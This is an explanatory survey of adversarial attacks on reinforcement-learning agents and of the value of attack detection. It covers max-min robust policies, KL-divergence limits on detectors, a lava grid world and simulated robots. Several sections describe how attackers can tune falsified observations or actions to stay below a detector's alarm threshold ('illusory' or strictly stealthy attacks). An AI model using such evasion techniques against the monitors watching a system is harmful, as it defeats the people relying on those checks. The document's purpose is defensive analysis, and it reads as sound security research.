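# When the attacker is too strong for a robust defence: what attack detection can add

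## Robust policies, feasible attacks and detectors: the basic ideas

A robust policy is a rule for acting that a designer chooses for how well it performs under the worst interference it might face. The idea is used in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards), control engineering and computer security. If an attacker can change enough of what a system senses or does, however, even the best available policy may do badly. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) conclude from this that defenders must get better at detection, so that an attacker who wants to avoid being caught has fewer attacks to choose from. Judging that advice requires some game theory and statistics.

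### An agent and its attacker

A house's central heating controller reads a thermometer every few minutes and switches the boiler on or off. In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the agent. The state is the true situation, here the temperatures of each room, the radiators and the outside air. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, here a single thermometer reading that may be off by half a degree. The action is "on" or "off". After each action the agent gets a reward, a number that scores the step, such as points for a comfortable room minus the price of the gas. A policy is a rule that sets the action for any observation ("below 19 degrees, on"), and its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones.

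An attacker can interfere at each point of this loop, so McMahan and colleagues list four attack surfaces. A state attack changes the world itself, for example by opening a window. An observation attack falsifies the reading without changing the room. An action attack changes the command on its way to the boiler, so that "on" arrives as "off". A reward attack falsifies the score, which matters most for an agent that is still learning, because it then adjusts its policy in the wrong direction. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts the agent's policy as a further target.

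The feasible attack set contains the manipulations that are physically possible, that the attacker has the access to carry out, and that would not give the attacker away. It can vary from moment to moment. On a cold morning, for example, a false reading of 21 degrees might go unnoticed, but one of 60 would not. Researchers often simplify the set to an attack budget, a numerical limit on how far the attacker can change each reading or command.

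### The best guaranteed value

Suppose first that the attacker wants nothing except to harm the agent. The defender, who designs and runs the agent, then faces a max-min problem. For each policy π, find the feasible attack ν that leaves the lowest value V(π, ν). Then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

$$V^*(B)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in B}\;V(\pi,\nu)$$

Here B is the feasible attack set. Whatever the attacker does within B, the agent earns at least V*(B) on average. Some invented values for the heating controller illustrate this guarantee.

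| Policy | No attack | False readings | Blocked commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the thermometer | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Run the boiler by timetable | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When the attacker can use all three columns, both policies guarantee 0, so the defender's choice between them makes no difference. Removing only the false readings leaves the best guarantee at 0, while removing only the blocked commands raises it to 6, which the timetable achieves. The guarantee returns to the full 10 only when both attacks are removed.

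Removing attacks from B can never lower V*(B). A fixed policy's worst case cannot get worse when attacks are removed, so the old best policy still guarantees at least as much as before, and the defender may now find a better one.

This is nearly trivial, and it doesn't settle whether detection is worth having. A detector might remove no attacks, or it might remove the wrong ones, such as the false readings in the table when blocked commands are still possible. The formula also leaves out what a real defender pays for the detector.

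The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the agent loses. McMahan and colleagues allow for attackers with other goals, who choose whatever serves those goals best. Removing an attack can then leave the defender worse off. For example, a gas salesman who wants the boiler to burn more might make the thermometer read one degree too low. If the defender blocks that, his next-best option may be to jam the boiler on all night, which costs the household far more.

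### Who moves first

The order of "max" and "min" in the formula is also the order of moves, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then responds with full knowledge of it. This is a Stackelberg game, a model with a leader and a follower. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems that apply this model for security forces. One plans police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and the other assigns armed air marshals to flights in the United States. Both rest on the assumption that attackers watch before they strike, so the defender commits to a randomised schedule rather than a fixed one that an observer could learn.

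Committing first can be an advantage. In a small game from Korzhyk and colleagues, one player earns 1 if both sides choose at the same time, but 2.5 by committing in advance to an even chance between two moves, because the commitment changes the other side's best reply. This advantage disappears in finite two-player zero-sum games where both sides may randomise, because the value is the same whoever commits first.

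Korzhyk and colleagues also doubt that every attacker studies the defence first, because surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to spot. For detectors, though, it is sensible to assume that the attacker will do so, since they may be able to buy the same product or probe it to learn its threshold. A detection rate measured on attacks designed without any knowledge of the detector is a poor guide to how well it will work once attackers have studied it.

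### False alarms and misses

A detector is a statistical test that reduces recent data to a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For the heating system, the score might be the gap between the thermometer reading and the temperature that a model of the house predicts. An alarm when there is no attack is a false alarm, and an attack that leaves the score below the threshold is a miss.

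Suppose the gap normally follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one degree, and an attack shifts the whole curve up by two degrees. A threshold at two degrees gives false alarms on 2.3% of normal readings and misses half of the attacked ones. At one degree, misses fall to 16% but false alarms rise to 16% too. At three degrees, false alarms fall to 0.1% but 84% of attacked readings get through. Because the two curves overlap, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A thermometer half as noisy would reduce both, from 16% to 2.3% at a threshold of one degree.

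The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this to explain why bodies produce so much apparently needless pain, cough and anxiety: when a response does little harm and a missed danger may be fatal, the best setting gives frequent false alarms. In a factory, where each alarm may stop production, the same reasoning favours a setting that gives fewer false alarms. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good detector, which is a serious problem in network security.

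For any given false-alarm rate, the best possible test divides the probability of the data under attack by their probability in normal operation, and raises an alarm when this likelihood ratio is high enough. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has this test, which is the worst case for the attacker. Real defenders usually have a weaker test, because computing the ratio requires knowing in advance what the attack looks like.

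### How far attacked data differ from normal data

Even the best test can only work with whatever difference the attack makes to the data. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the distribution of the attacked data and Q that of the normal data, then

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the average evidence for P that one observation brings when P is true. bayesbitsbrains' *Bayes' rule & KL divergence*, an online tutorial, illustrates it with a coin that is either fair or comes up heads only a quarter of the time. Here the fair coin stands for normal operation and the loaded coin for an attack. A tail is 1.5 times as likely from the loaded coin, which is 0.585 bits of evidence for it. A head is half as likely, which is one bit against. If the coin is loaded, the average is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits per flip. One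 bit doubles the odds, so an observer who starts with odds of two to one that the coin is fair reaches even odds after about five flips, and two to one that it is loaded after about ten.

A more careful attacker could load the coin only slightly. At 49% heads, each flip gives about 0.0003 bits of evidence, so it takes about 3,500 flips to double the odds that the coin is loaded.

The divergence is not symmetric, because the average runs over the data that actually occur, as the online essay *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* explains at length. If an attack produces something that never happens in normal operation, D(P‖Q) is infinite and a single observation of it is enough to detect the attack. If an attack only stops something from happening, the evidence takes time to build up. Patil and colleagues put the attacked data first in the divergence, while *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer,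 McAleer and colleagues, 2022) puts the normal data first, so their numbers are not directly comparable, except that zero in one direction means zero in the other.

Patil and colleagues use a standard inequality to connect the divergence to the two errors:

$$\text{false-alarm probability}+\text{miss probability}\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{D/2}$$

Here D covers the whole record and uses natural logarithms. Five flips of the loaded coin give D ≈ 0.65, so the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 0.43. The test with the smallest sum raises an alarm at one head or none. It has 19% false alarms and 37% misses, which add up to about 0.55.

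When D is zero, the two error rates add up to at least 1, and guessing does just as well as any detector. An alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time, whatever the data, has 5% false alarms and 95% misses. No detector can do better, because the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and then any pattern that triggers the alarm turns up exactly as often without an attack as with one. *Effective Secrecy* (2013), a paper on hidden communication, notes that a watcher who tolerates no false alarms misses everything, and one who tolerates no misses raises an alarm every time. Control theorists call an attack with zero divergence "strictly stealthy", as in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) and *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022).

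Such an attack can still do harm, though perhaps less than the attacker would like. Franzmeyer and colleagues give a one-step example. The world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent must act on what it observes. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts that to 0, but the rarer state then appears two thirds of the time, which anyone counting the observations will notice. To keep the frequencies right, the attacker can lie every time the rarer state occurs but only half the time when the more common one does. The agent then earns 1/6 on average. The detector never raises a justified alarm in this example, and its only benefit is that the agent earns 1/6 instead of 0 because the attacker has to stay hidden.

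If the defender holds the false-alarm rate fixed and the attack keeps producing the same divergence per step, the chance of missing the attack shrinks exponentially as the record grows. The longer a steady attack runs, then, the more damage it can do, but the easier it is to detect. Patil and colleagues caution that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth for short records, which are all a defender has when it must decide quickly.

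### Detection and its neighbours

An alarm does not stop an attack by itself, so the defender also needs a fallback, such as shutting the boiler down or switching to the timetable. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe defence as detection followed by a contingency action, and they argue that attackers avoid detection because of that second step. Detection removes an attack from the feasible set if the fallback comes in time to prevent the harm, or if the attacker minds being caught enough not to try. Patil and colleagues model this aversion to being caught by having the attacker maximise the damage minus λ times the divergence. When λ is near zero, the attacker does not care about being noticed and the detector deters almost nothing.

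Three other defences are often called detection too. Correction means producing the right output despite the attack, for instance by taking the median of three thermometer readings when only one is false. Verification means obtaining data through a channel the attacker cannot alter, as when a resident reads a mercury thermometer on the wall. Prevention means making the manipulation impossible, for instance by locking the sensor in a cabinet, so it involves no threshold and no false alarms.

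In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, Tadj (2026) simulates a food plant in which a falsified energy meter raises the cost of missing production targets by 71%. The defence detects the attack in 89% of runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, and limits the increase to 9%. This reduction depends on correction as well as detection, because the software also disconnects the suspect sensor and recomputes the plant's state from the moment the attack began. A fully informed attacker can raise the cost by 93% without setting off the alarm. Verification with a second meter on an independent path limits that increase to about 15%, but Tadj finds that the second meter makes the damage worse if the attacker can reach both meters through the same network.

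For any system under attack, we need to know at what point the best defence without a detector fails, and how much a detector helps at that point if the attacker knows it is there. We also need to know what harm the detector's false alarms and fallbacks do, and which attacks still get through.

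## A grid world with unmonitored edges

McMahan and colleagues test their theory on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps to reach the bottom-right one. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. It earns 1 for entering the goal and 1 for each further step there, and it loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, nine to the right and nine down. An undisturbed agent therefore arrives on step 18, waits for the last two steps, and earns 3.

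The defender monitors most of the grid, and the attacker does not act there because it would risk detection. Two regions, at the top right and the bottom left, are unmonitored, and inside them the attacker can do anything its attack surface allows. The agent's usual route runs through the top-right region.

### Finding the worst attack

The attacker has to plan ahead, because steering the agent slowly towards a field of lava can do more damage than pushing it into a single lava cell now. McMahan and colleagues show that the attacker's planning problem, like the agent's, is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, and the decision-maker collects rewards along the way. They call the attacker's version a meta-MDP because its environment contains the agent as well as the grid.

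To build it, they divide every step into four moments, or "subtimes":

| Subtime | What the attacker knows | What it may replace | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state | The state | The environment produces an observation |
| 2 | State and observation | The observation | The agent's policy picks an action |
| 3 | State, observation and action | The action | The environment produces a reward |
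| 4 | All of these and the reward | The reward | The agent receives the reward and the next step begins |

The attacker can treat the agent's fixed policy as part of the environment, because the policy produces each action with a certain probability given an observation, much as the environment produces each next state. At each subtime, the attacker chooses among the feasible manipulations. If it only wants to do harm, its reward is minus the agent's reward. An attacker with another aim might instead get 1 each time the agent makes the move the attacker wanted. Because rewards come only at every fourth subtime, McMahan and colleagues spread the discount over all four. If a reward one step later counts for 0.96 of a reward now, the discount factor for each subtime is about 0.99.

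The attacker only needs to remember what has happened within the current step, which keeps the problem small. On the grid, an attacker that leaves the rewards alone has about 60,000 situations to consider, most of them combinations of a true cell, a displayed cell and one of five moves. In general, the computing time grows as a fixed power of the size of the environment and the policy (polynomial time). The attacker doesn't need a map or a copy of the policy, because it can learn a good attack by trial and error while it interferes, using the same algorithms that train agents.

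An agent with a memory is harder to attack in this way, because the effort is polynomial in the size of a table that lists an action for every history the agent can remember. On this grid, there are already a million histories for an agent that remembers three observations.

McMahan and colleagues compute the best attack on the agent's ordinary policy for each of three attack surfaces. When the attacker falsifies the agent's perceived location, the agent makes moves that would be right in another cell, walks into lava and ends with −100, the equivalent of five lava penalties. When the attacker replaces the agent's moves, the agent ends with −160, or eight penalties. Moving the agent to another cell does the least damage, bringing the score down only to 0. The attacker can drop the agent into lava, but the agent sees where it is and steps straight out.

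### Finding the best defence

Preparing for one known attack is not enough, because the attacker can switch to another. McMahan and colleagues add that the attacker could lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker. So they look for the policy that performs best against the worst attack it could face.

To find it, they take the same sequence of subtimes but let the agent choose its action freely instead of following a fixed policy. The planning problem becomes a partially observable turn-based stochastic game. The two sides take turns, and the attacker sees everything while the agent sees only an observation that may be false.

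Solving this game is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The game remains NP-hard if the defender accepts a nearly optimal policy, and if policies may depend only on the current observation. The proof starts from any problem in which an agent sees the world through an incomplete sensor, such as a robot that can tell it is in a corridor but not which one. This problem becomes an instance of the game if the agent is given perfect sight and faces an attacker whose only feasible manipulation is to replace the true state with what the incomplete sensor would have shown. The best defence against this attacker is the best policy for the original problem, and earlier work had shown that such problems are NP-hard. Since this attacker has no choices to make, the difficulty comes from the missing information.

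If the agent always sees the true state, the defender can find the best policy efficiently by working backwards from the last step. For attacks on actions by an attacker who only wants to do harm, the calculation is

$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{a^\dagger\in B(s,a)}\Big[\,r(s,a^\dagger)+\mathbb{E}\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

Here V_h(s) is the score the agent can guarantee from cell s at step h onwards, a is the move it chooses, a† is the move the attacker passes on, and s′ is the next cell. The defender first calculates the value of every cell at the last step, then uses those values for the step before, and so on back to the start. On this grid that takes about 50,000 comparisons (20 steps, 100 cells, five moves and up to five replacements for each), which a laptop can do almost instantly. The same method handles attackers with goals of their own, because the defender can work out their best reply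 at every step.

The resulting policy never needs to randomise, because the attacker sees each move before replacing it. A random schedule helps airport patrols because the attacker there has to act before knowing where the patrol will be.

On the last step, an unmonitored cell beside lava is worth −20, since the attacker can turn any move into a step into the lava. One step earlier, the unmonitored cells next to that one are dangerous too. With each earlier step the danger reaches further into the unmonitored regions, but it stops at their borders, because in a monitored cell the agent's own move takes effect. The policy that McMahan and colleagues compute therefore avoids both regions and goes through the gap between them. It still earns 3 under the strongest possible attack.

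The agent loses nothing by being robust here because one of the shortest routes runs through the gap between the two unmonitored regions. If the regions met, every route to the goal would cross unmonitored cells, and an attacker who controlled moves there could hold the agent in place until time ran out. The agent could then guarantee itself no more than 0, which it could also get by never leaving its corner.

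### Without the monitoring

McMahan and colleagues don't test the case in which the best defence fails, but the grid is simple enough that we can work out what would happen. If the defender switches off all monitoring, the attacker can use its surface in every cell.

| What the attacker can falsify everywhere | Best score the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The cell the agent believes it is in | 3 |
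| The cell the agent is really in | 0 |
| The agent's moves | −160 or less |

If the attacker can replace every move, the agent's policy has no influence on what happens, so every policy has the same value and looking for the best one is pointless. The attacker can repeat the sequence of moves that produced −160 in the experiment, and may find a worse one because the whole grid is open to it.

An attacker who can move the agent anywhere can put it back in the starting corner before each step, so it never enters the goal. The agent can still see where it has landed and avoid stepping into lava, which guarantees a return of 0 as long as every lava cell has a way out.

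False observations don't reduce the reward the agent can earn on this grid. The agent knows where it starts and every move works, so it can memorise 18 safe moves, ignore everything it sees, and still earn 3. It does have to keep count of its moves. A policy that chose each move only from the displayed cell would fail, because the attacker could display the same cell every time and the agent would repeat the same move until it hit a wall.

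The memorised route stops working once the moves become unreliable. If each move has a 5% chance of going astray, all 18 go as planned only about 40% of the time. An agent that can't see where it is can't correct for a slip, so it carries on from the wrong cell and may miss the goal or walk into lava. A single lava penalty is nearly seven times what a perfect run earns. When the attacker can display anything, no policy can guarantee more than the best plan that ignores the display, unless the agent can tell from its rewards where it is.

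Whether an attacker is "too powerful" therefore depends on the attack surface as well as on how much the attacker can change. It has little to do with how hard the defence is to compute. False observations make the problem NP-hard in general, but they can do no harm on this grid. The best defence against replaced moves is quick to compute but worthless without monitoring.

### Does the attacker's strength call for detection?

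At the end of the paper, McMahan and colleagues concede that their optimal defence "may not be useful if the attacker is too powerful" and call better detection "critical".

The argument is reasonable, but they don't prove it. Their model takes the feasible attack set as given, and their proofs cover how to attack and defend once that set is fixed. The model contains no detector, no false alarms and no chance of the attacker being caught, and they don't vary the monitoring in the experiment. On the grid, monitoring deters every attack wherever it exists and none elsewhere. Prevention, such as encrypting the link that carries the agent's moves, would also shrink the set, so the need for a smaller set is not by itself a reason to prefer detection.

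The grid also shows that detection alone may achieve little. Different moves from the same cell lead to different cells, so an agent that sees its true position would notice a replaced move after one step, with no false alarms. But even the best possible detector doesn't help the agent here, because the attacker also controls the next move.

To benefit from detection, the defender needs a fallback that the attacker can't override. If the defender can cut the power to the agent's motors at the first alarm, and no lava lies next to the route, the guarantee rises from −160 or less to 0. It can't get back to 3, because the attacker can always replace one move early on to trigger the shutdown. A spare command link would be better, because the agent could continue to the goal after the alarm. The worst single replacement sends it one cell backwards, which adds two steps, so it reaches the goal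 on step 20 and earns 1.

### Loud and quiet attacks

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the step that McMahan and colleagues leave out. The attacker can choose a loud attack or a quiet one. The loud attack does damage L if the detector misses it. The detector catches it with probability d, in which case the defender loses only c, which covers the loss from using the fallback and any harm done before the alarm. The quiet attack does damage q and never raises an alarm.

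An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible expects (1 − d)L + dc from the loud attack and q from the quiet one. If c is less than L, it goes quiet only when

$$d>\frac{L-q}{L-c}$$

With L = 100, q = 10 and c = 5, the detector has to catch about 95% of loud attacks to make the attacker give them up. If c is at least as large as q, the right-hand side is 1 or more, and no detector is good enough.

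The defender's expected loss looks like this:

| Share of loud attacks caught | Loss when the fallback costs 5 | Loss when the fallback costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 60 |
| 90% | 14.5 | 28 |
| 95% | 10 | 24 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 |

With the low-loss fallback, a detector that catches 90% of loud attacks reduces the defender's loss by 85.5 points. All of that reduction comes from interrupting attacks, since the attacker still has every attack available. The attacker switches to quiet attacks only when the detector catches about 95% of loud ones. At that point it expects the same damage from either kind, so the switch itself doesn't reduce the defender's loss. Above that rate, a better detector has no further effect, and the defender can reduce the remaining 10-point loss only by finding some way to limit quiet attacks.

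With the more damaging fallback, a perfect detector still reduces the loss from 100 to 20, but the attacker never switches to the quiet attack, because triggering the fallback does more damage. If the fallback caused a loss of more than 100, the defender would do better to ignore the detector and let the attack run. So detection reduces the loss only if the fallback does less damage than the loud attack, and it makes this kind of attacker switch to the quiet attack only if the fallback does less damage than that attack too.

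Deterrence becomes valuable when getting caught hurts the attacker too. Suppose it loses k whenever the detector catches it, for instance because it goes to prison or loses access that took months to obtain. The condition becomes

$$d>\frac{L-q}{L-c+k}$$

With k = 50 and the cheap fallback, the threshold falls from 95% to about 62%. The defender's expected loss drops from 41 points just below the threshold to 10 just above it. This is the effect McMahan and colleagues have in mind, and it depends on the attacker having something to lose. For an anonymous attacker in another country who can try again, k may be close to zero.

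False alarms lower the score even when nobody attacks. Suppose the detector catches 95% of loud attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, and each false alarm loses 5 points. That is an average loss of 0.05 points per ordinary day, against a saving of 90 points on a day with an attack. The detector raises the average score if attacks come more often than about once in 1,800 days.

### Where the quiet damage comes from

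The model treats q as fixed, but q depends on what the detector can observe and on what counts as normal. In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a controller that relies on a compromised actuator to carry out its commands. The controller sees every state but learns its average reward only at the end. They prove that a steady deviation can stay hidden for ever only if it leaves the probabilities of moving between states unchanged. On McMahan and colleagues' grid, this rules out every hidden attack on moves, so q is zero.

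Attacks may be harder to detect in a system with more randomness. In one of Santi and colleagues' examples, the controller always chooses an action that earns a reward of 5 and leads to one of two states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Another action has the same probabilities but earns only 4. If the actuator substitutes it every time, the controller can't detect the change from the states, however long it watches. Substituting a third action, which earns 3, does more immediate harm but is detectable because it leads to each state half the time. Their formula for the error rates implies that the chance of missing this substitution eventually halves with every three or four visits, if the controller holds its false-alarm rate fixed. A controller that could read its reward at each step would catch both substitutions immediately, so a second source of data might help more here than a better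 test on the states.

Santi and colleagues divide the attacker's total damage into a part that leaves no trace and a part that leaves evidence, which correspond roughly to q and to the extra damage of a loud attack. They add that the defender can influence the hidden part by choosing a different normal policy. Suppose we change their example slightly so that the hidden substitute earns 1 instead of 4. The action that earns 5 would then guarantee only 1 against a hidden attacker. The action that earns 3 would guarantee 3, ignoring later states, because it has no hidden substitute.

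This complicates McMahan and colleagues' advice. In their model, the feasible set depends on the current state, observation and action, but not on the policy. But when a detector compares behaviour with what is normal, the policy determines what counts as normal, and therefore which attacks can stay hidden. So the defender has to choose the policy and the detector together.

### Adding the detector to the game

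*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, a 2021 paper on attacks that replace actions, proposed as future work a game in which the defender tries to keep performance and detectability high and the attacker tries to keep both low. Several papers from 2026 include the detector. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender moves first by placing a limited number of detectors in a computer network, and the attacker, who knows where they are, plans the best route around them. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how long an agent needs to learn to detect an attack with how long the attacker needs to learn to hide it, including when the attacker attacks only occasionally.

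*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) comes closest to the game that McMahan and colleagues' conclusion calls for. In its simulation, drivers choose their routes from reported travel times, while an attacker adds false delays to make the traffic worse. The detector sees the reported times over several recent steps and decides whether to raise an alarm. An alarm stops further falsification, and a false alarm carries a fixed penalty.

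They set no attack budget, arguing that the risk of detection already makes a rational attacker limit itself. To find out by how much, they train attackers and detectors in turns. Each new attacker learns to beat the current mixture of detectors, and each new detector learns to beat the current mixture of attackers, until neither side gains much from another round. The resulting detector has been trained against attackers that adapted to earlier detectors.

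On two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, their detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better than the best alternative defence. It is less clear how much of the damage the detector prevents. In their results, they write that it limits the deviation from normal travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38%, but in their conclusion they write "to" 34%, which means something different. The guarantee is approximate, because it covers the worst attacker found in training, which may not be the worst possible.

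In their simulation, responding to an alarm also does unusually little harm. After a correct alarm, the false delays disappear and drivers get accurate travel times again, so the only harm is what the attack had already done. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a real navigation service might fall back on historical averages and a few trusted road sensors. Drivers would then lose much of their live traffic information, perhaps during rush hour. If that caused longer delays than an undetected attack could, an attacker would have reason to set off the alarm on purpose.

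## Simulated robots with falsified observations

On the grid, an agent whose moves always work can memorise its route and ignore a false display, but a robot that has to keep its balance needs its sensors, because small errors grow and it has no other way to detect which way it is falling. Researchers study this problem mostly on simulated robots. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and in Pendulum, a motor swings a weight up and holds it there. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. These four earn most of their reward by moving forward.

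The observation is a list of positions, angles and speeds (17 numbers for HalfCheetah), and the attacker adds errors to it. Franzmeyer and colleagues scale the readings so that the largest is 1. A budget of 0.2 then lets the attacker shift one reading by 0.2 at each step, or several readings by smaller amounts. Other researchers scale and measure the errors differently, so budgets from different papers are not directly comparable.

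### Training against false readings

The first defences, in 2017, mixed falsified observations into the training data. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes one by Behzadan and Munir, who regularly added falsified observations chosen to make the agent's estimates of future reward as wrong as possible.

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues formalised the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) describes it as a game. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and picks an observation from B(s), a set of states close to s. The agent acts on that observation, but the next state depends on the true state and the agent's action.

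Zhang and colleagues showed that there may be no policy that is best under attack from every starting state. If the attacker can make two situations that require opposite moves look identical, an agent without memory has to treat them alike, so the best policy for a robot that starts in one is bad for a robot that starts in the other. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds on a later result that removes this conflict when no feasible false reading changes which action is best. In that case, the best policy without attacks is also the best policy under attack. The condition is plausible for small errors, but a large enough attack budget will break it.

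In 2021, Zhang and colleagues began training the attacker as well as the agent. The two take turns, with the attacker learning by trial and error, as on the grid, and the agent learning to withstand each new attack. This method, called ATLA, is still in use, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing robust training methods, includes a version of it.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) contrasts such attack-driven training with methods that add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty might, for example, discourage the agent from choosing very different actions for nearly identical observations. The penalty's weight controls how much ordinary reward the agent gives up to reduce the penalty.

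Randomised smoothing, which researchers also applied to reinforcement learning in 2021, needs no attacker in training. The defender adds random noise to every reading before the policy receives it, to mask small false shifts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, a shift of 0.05 can change the probability of any action by at most 10 percentage points in one step, and a shift of 0.2 by at most 38. Stronger noise would protect against larger shifts but hide more of the true state from the agent.

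Most of this work assumes that the agent reacts only to its latest observation. An agent with a memory could compare each reading with what its last action should have produced, so its policy would include a simple attack detector. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* presents what it calls the first algorithm for finding approximate solutions when both the agent and the attacker have memories.

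### What robust training costs

Li and colleagues measured how much normal performance an agent loses when it trains against the strongest attacker. They trained 17 agents per method and tested them under six kinds of attack, with budgets between 0.05 and 0.15. The table gives the average return without an attack and under the worst of the six.

| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack / worst attack | Worst-case training: no attack / worst attack | Li and colleagues' method: no attack / worst attack |
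|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training protects the robots but lowers their normal return by between 32% and 72%. An Ant trained this way gets a return of 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 under attack, so it is robust, but its return is so low that few people would want to use it.

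In theory the loss is avoidable, since under the condition above both kinds of training have the same best policy. Li and colleagues attribute it to how agents learn. An agent improves its policy in small steps, each of which has to raise its score. A very strong attacker lowers the scores of all the fragile policies between a mediocre robust policy and a better one, so the agent stays at the mediocre policy. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

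Their own method mixes some ordinary training with training against a weaker attacker, which looks for the false reading that most changes the agent's choice of action, whether or not that change is the most harmful. Their robots match or beat ordinarily trained ones on Hopper and Walker2d, and come within 7% of them on the other two. So at these budgets, much of the trade-off between normal performance and robustness seems to come from the training method, and better training can remove that part.

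Their robots still lose between 34% and 64% of their normal return under the worst of the six attacks, and a seventh attack might do worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, found a similar result on real robots that act on camera images and written instructions, which they attacked with printed patches placed in view. Their defence raised the average success rate under attack from 20.3% to 45.8%, so the robots still failed more than half the time.

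### Larger budgets

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested how well robust defences work as the budget grows from 0.05 to 0.2. (One sentence of their paper gives the smaller budget as 0.02, but the appendix confirms 0.05.) They report that smoothing improved results under attack by 61% at a budget of 0.05 and by 15% at 0.2, while training with a learned attacker improved results by 10% and 8%, respectively.

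The 61% looks like a mistake. In their appendix, they score each attack by how much it reduces the agent's return, on a scale where 100 is roughly the worst they observed. Against a learned SA-MDP attack, the defences did this:

| Budget | No defence | Smoothing | Training with a learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 87 | 72 | 79 |

Three of the four reported improvements match the differences in this table, but for smoothing at the small budget the difference is 35 points, not the reported 61. The only difference of 61 in the appendix is for a simpler attack on CartPole, where the score rises from 3 to 64 when the agent uses smoothing. If that entry is right, the noise harmed the agent far more than the attack did.

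The corrected figure still supports their main point. Smoothing removes about 40% of the damage at the small budget and about 17% at the large one, while training with a learned attacker helps little at either. At a budget of 0.2, both defences have some value, but most of the damage remains.

### Adding a detector

Next, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave non-robust agents a detector that Haider and colleagues published in 2023. The detector learns from normal runs to predict what the robot will observe next, and scores each observation by how far it departs from the prediction. A rule called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") adds up the amounts by which the scores exceed their normal average. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, set to give a false alarm in 3% of normal runs.

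They then trained two attackers. One only minimises the agent's return. The other must also keep the divergence between attacked and normal observations below a limit, which they matched to the detector's sensitivity on each robot. During training, the penalty for divergence grows whenever this attacker exceeds the limit. They call this second kind of attack an illusory attack. Each figure in the table covers 1,000 runs (200 for each of five random seeds) at a budget of 0.2. The brackets show the share of runs that the detector caught.

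| Robot | Return without attack | Under the unrestricted attack | Under the illusory attack | Illusory damage as a share of unrestricted damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | over 99% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 67% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 71% |

The detector catches the unrestricted attack almost every time, but flags the illusory attack only about as often as it raises false alarms. An attacker who wants to stay hidden does about a third less damage on three of the robots and almost the same damage on CartPole. If the detector deterred every unrestricted attack, it would reduce the damage by about a quarter on average. That is somewhat more than smoothing achieves at the same budget, although the comparison is rough because the two averages use different scales.

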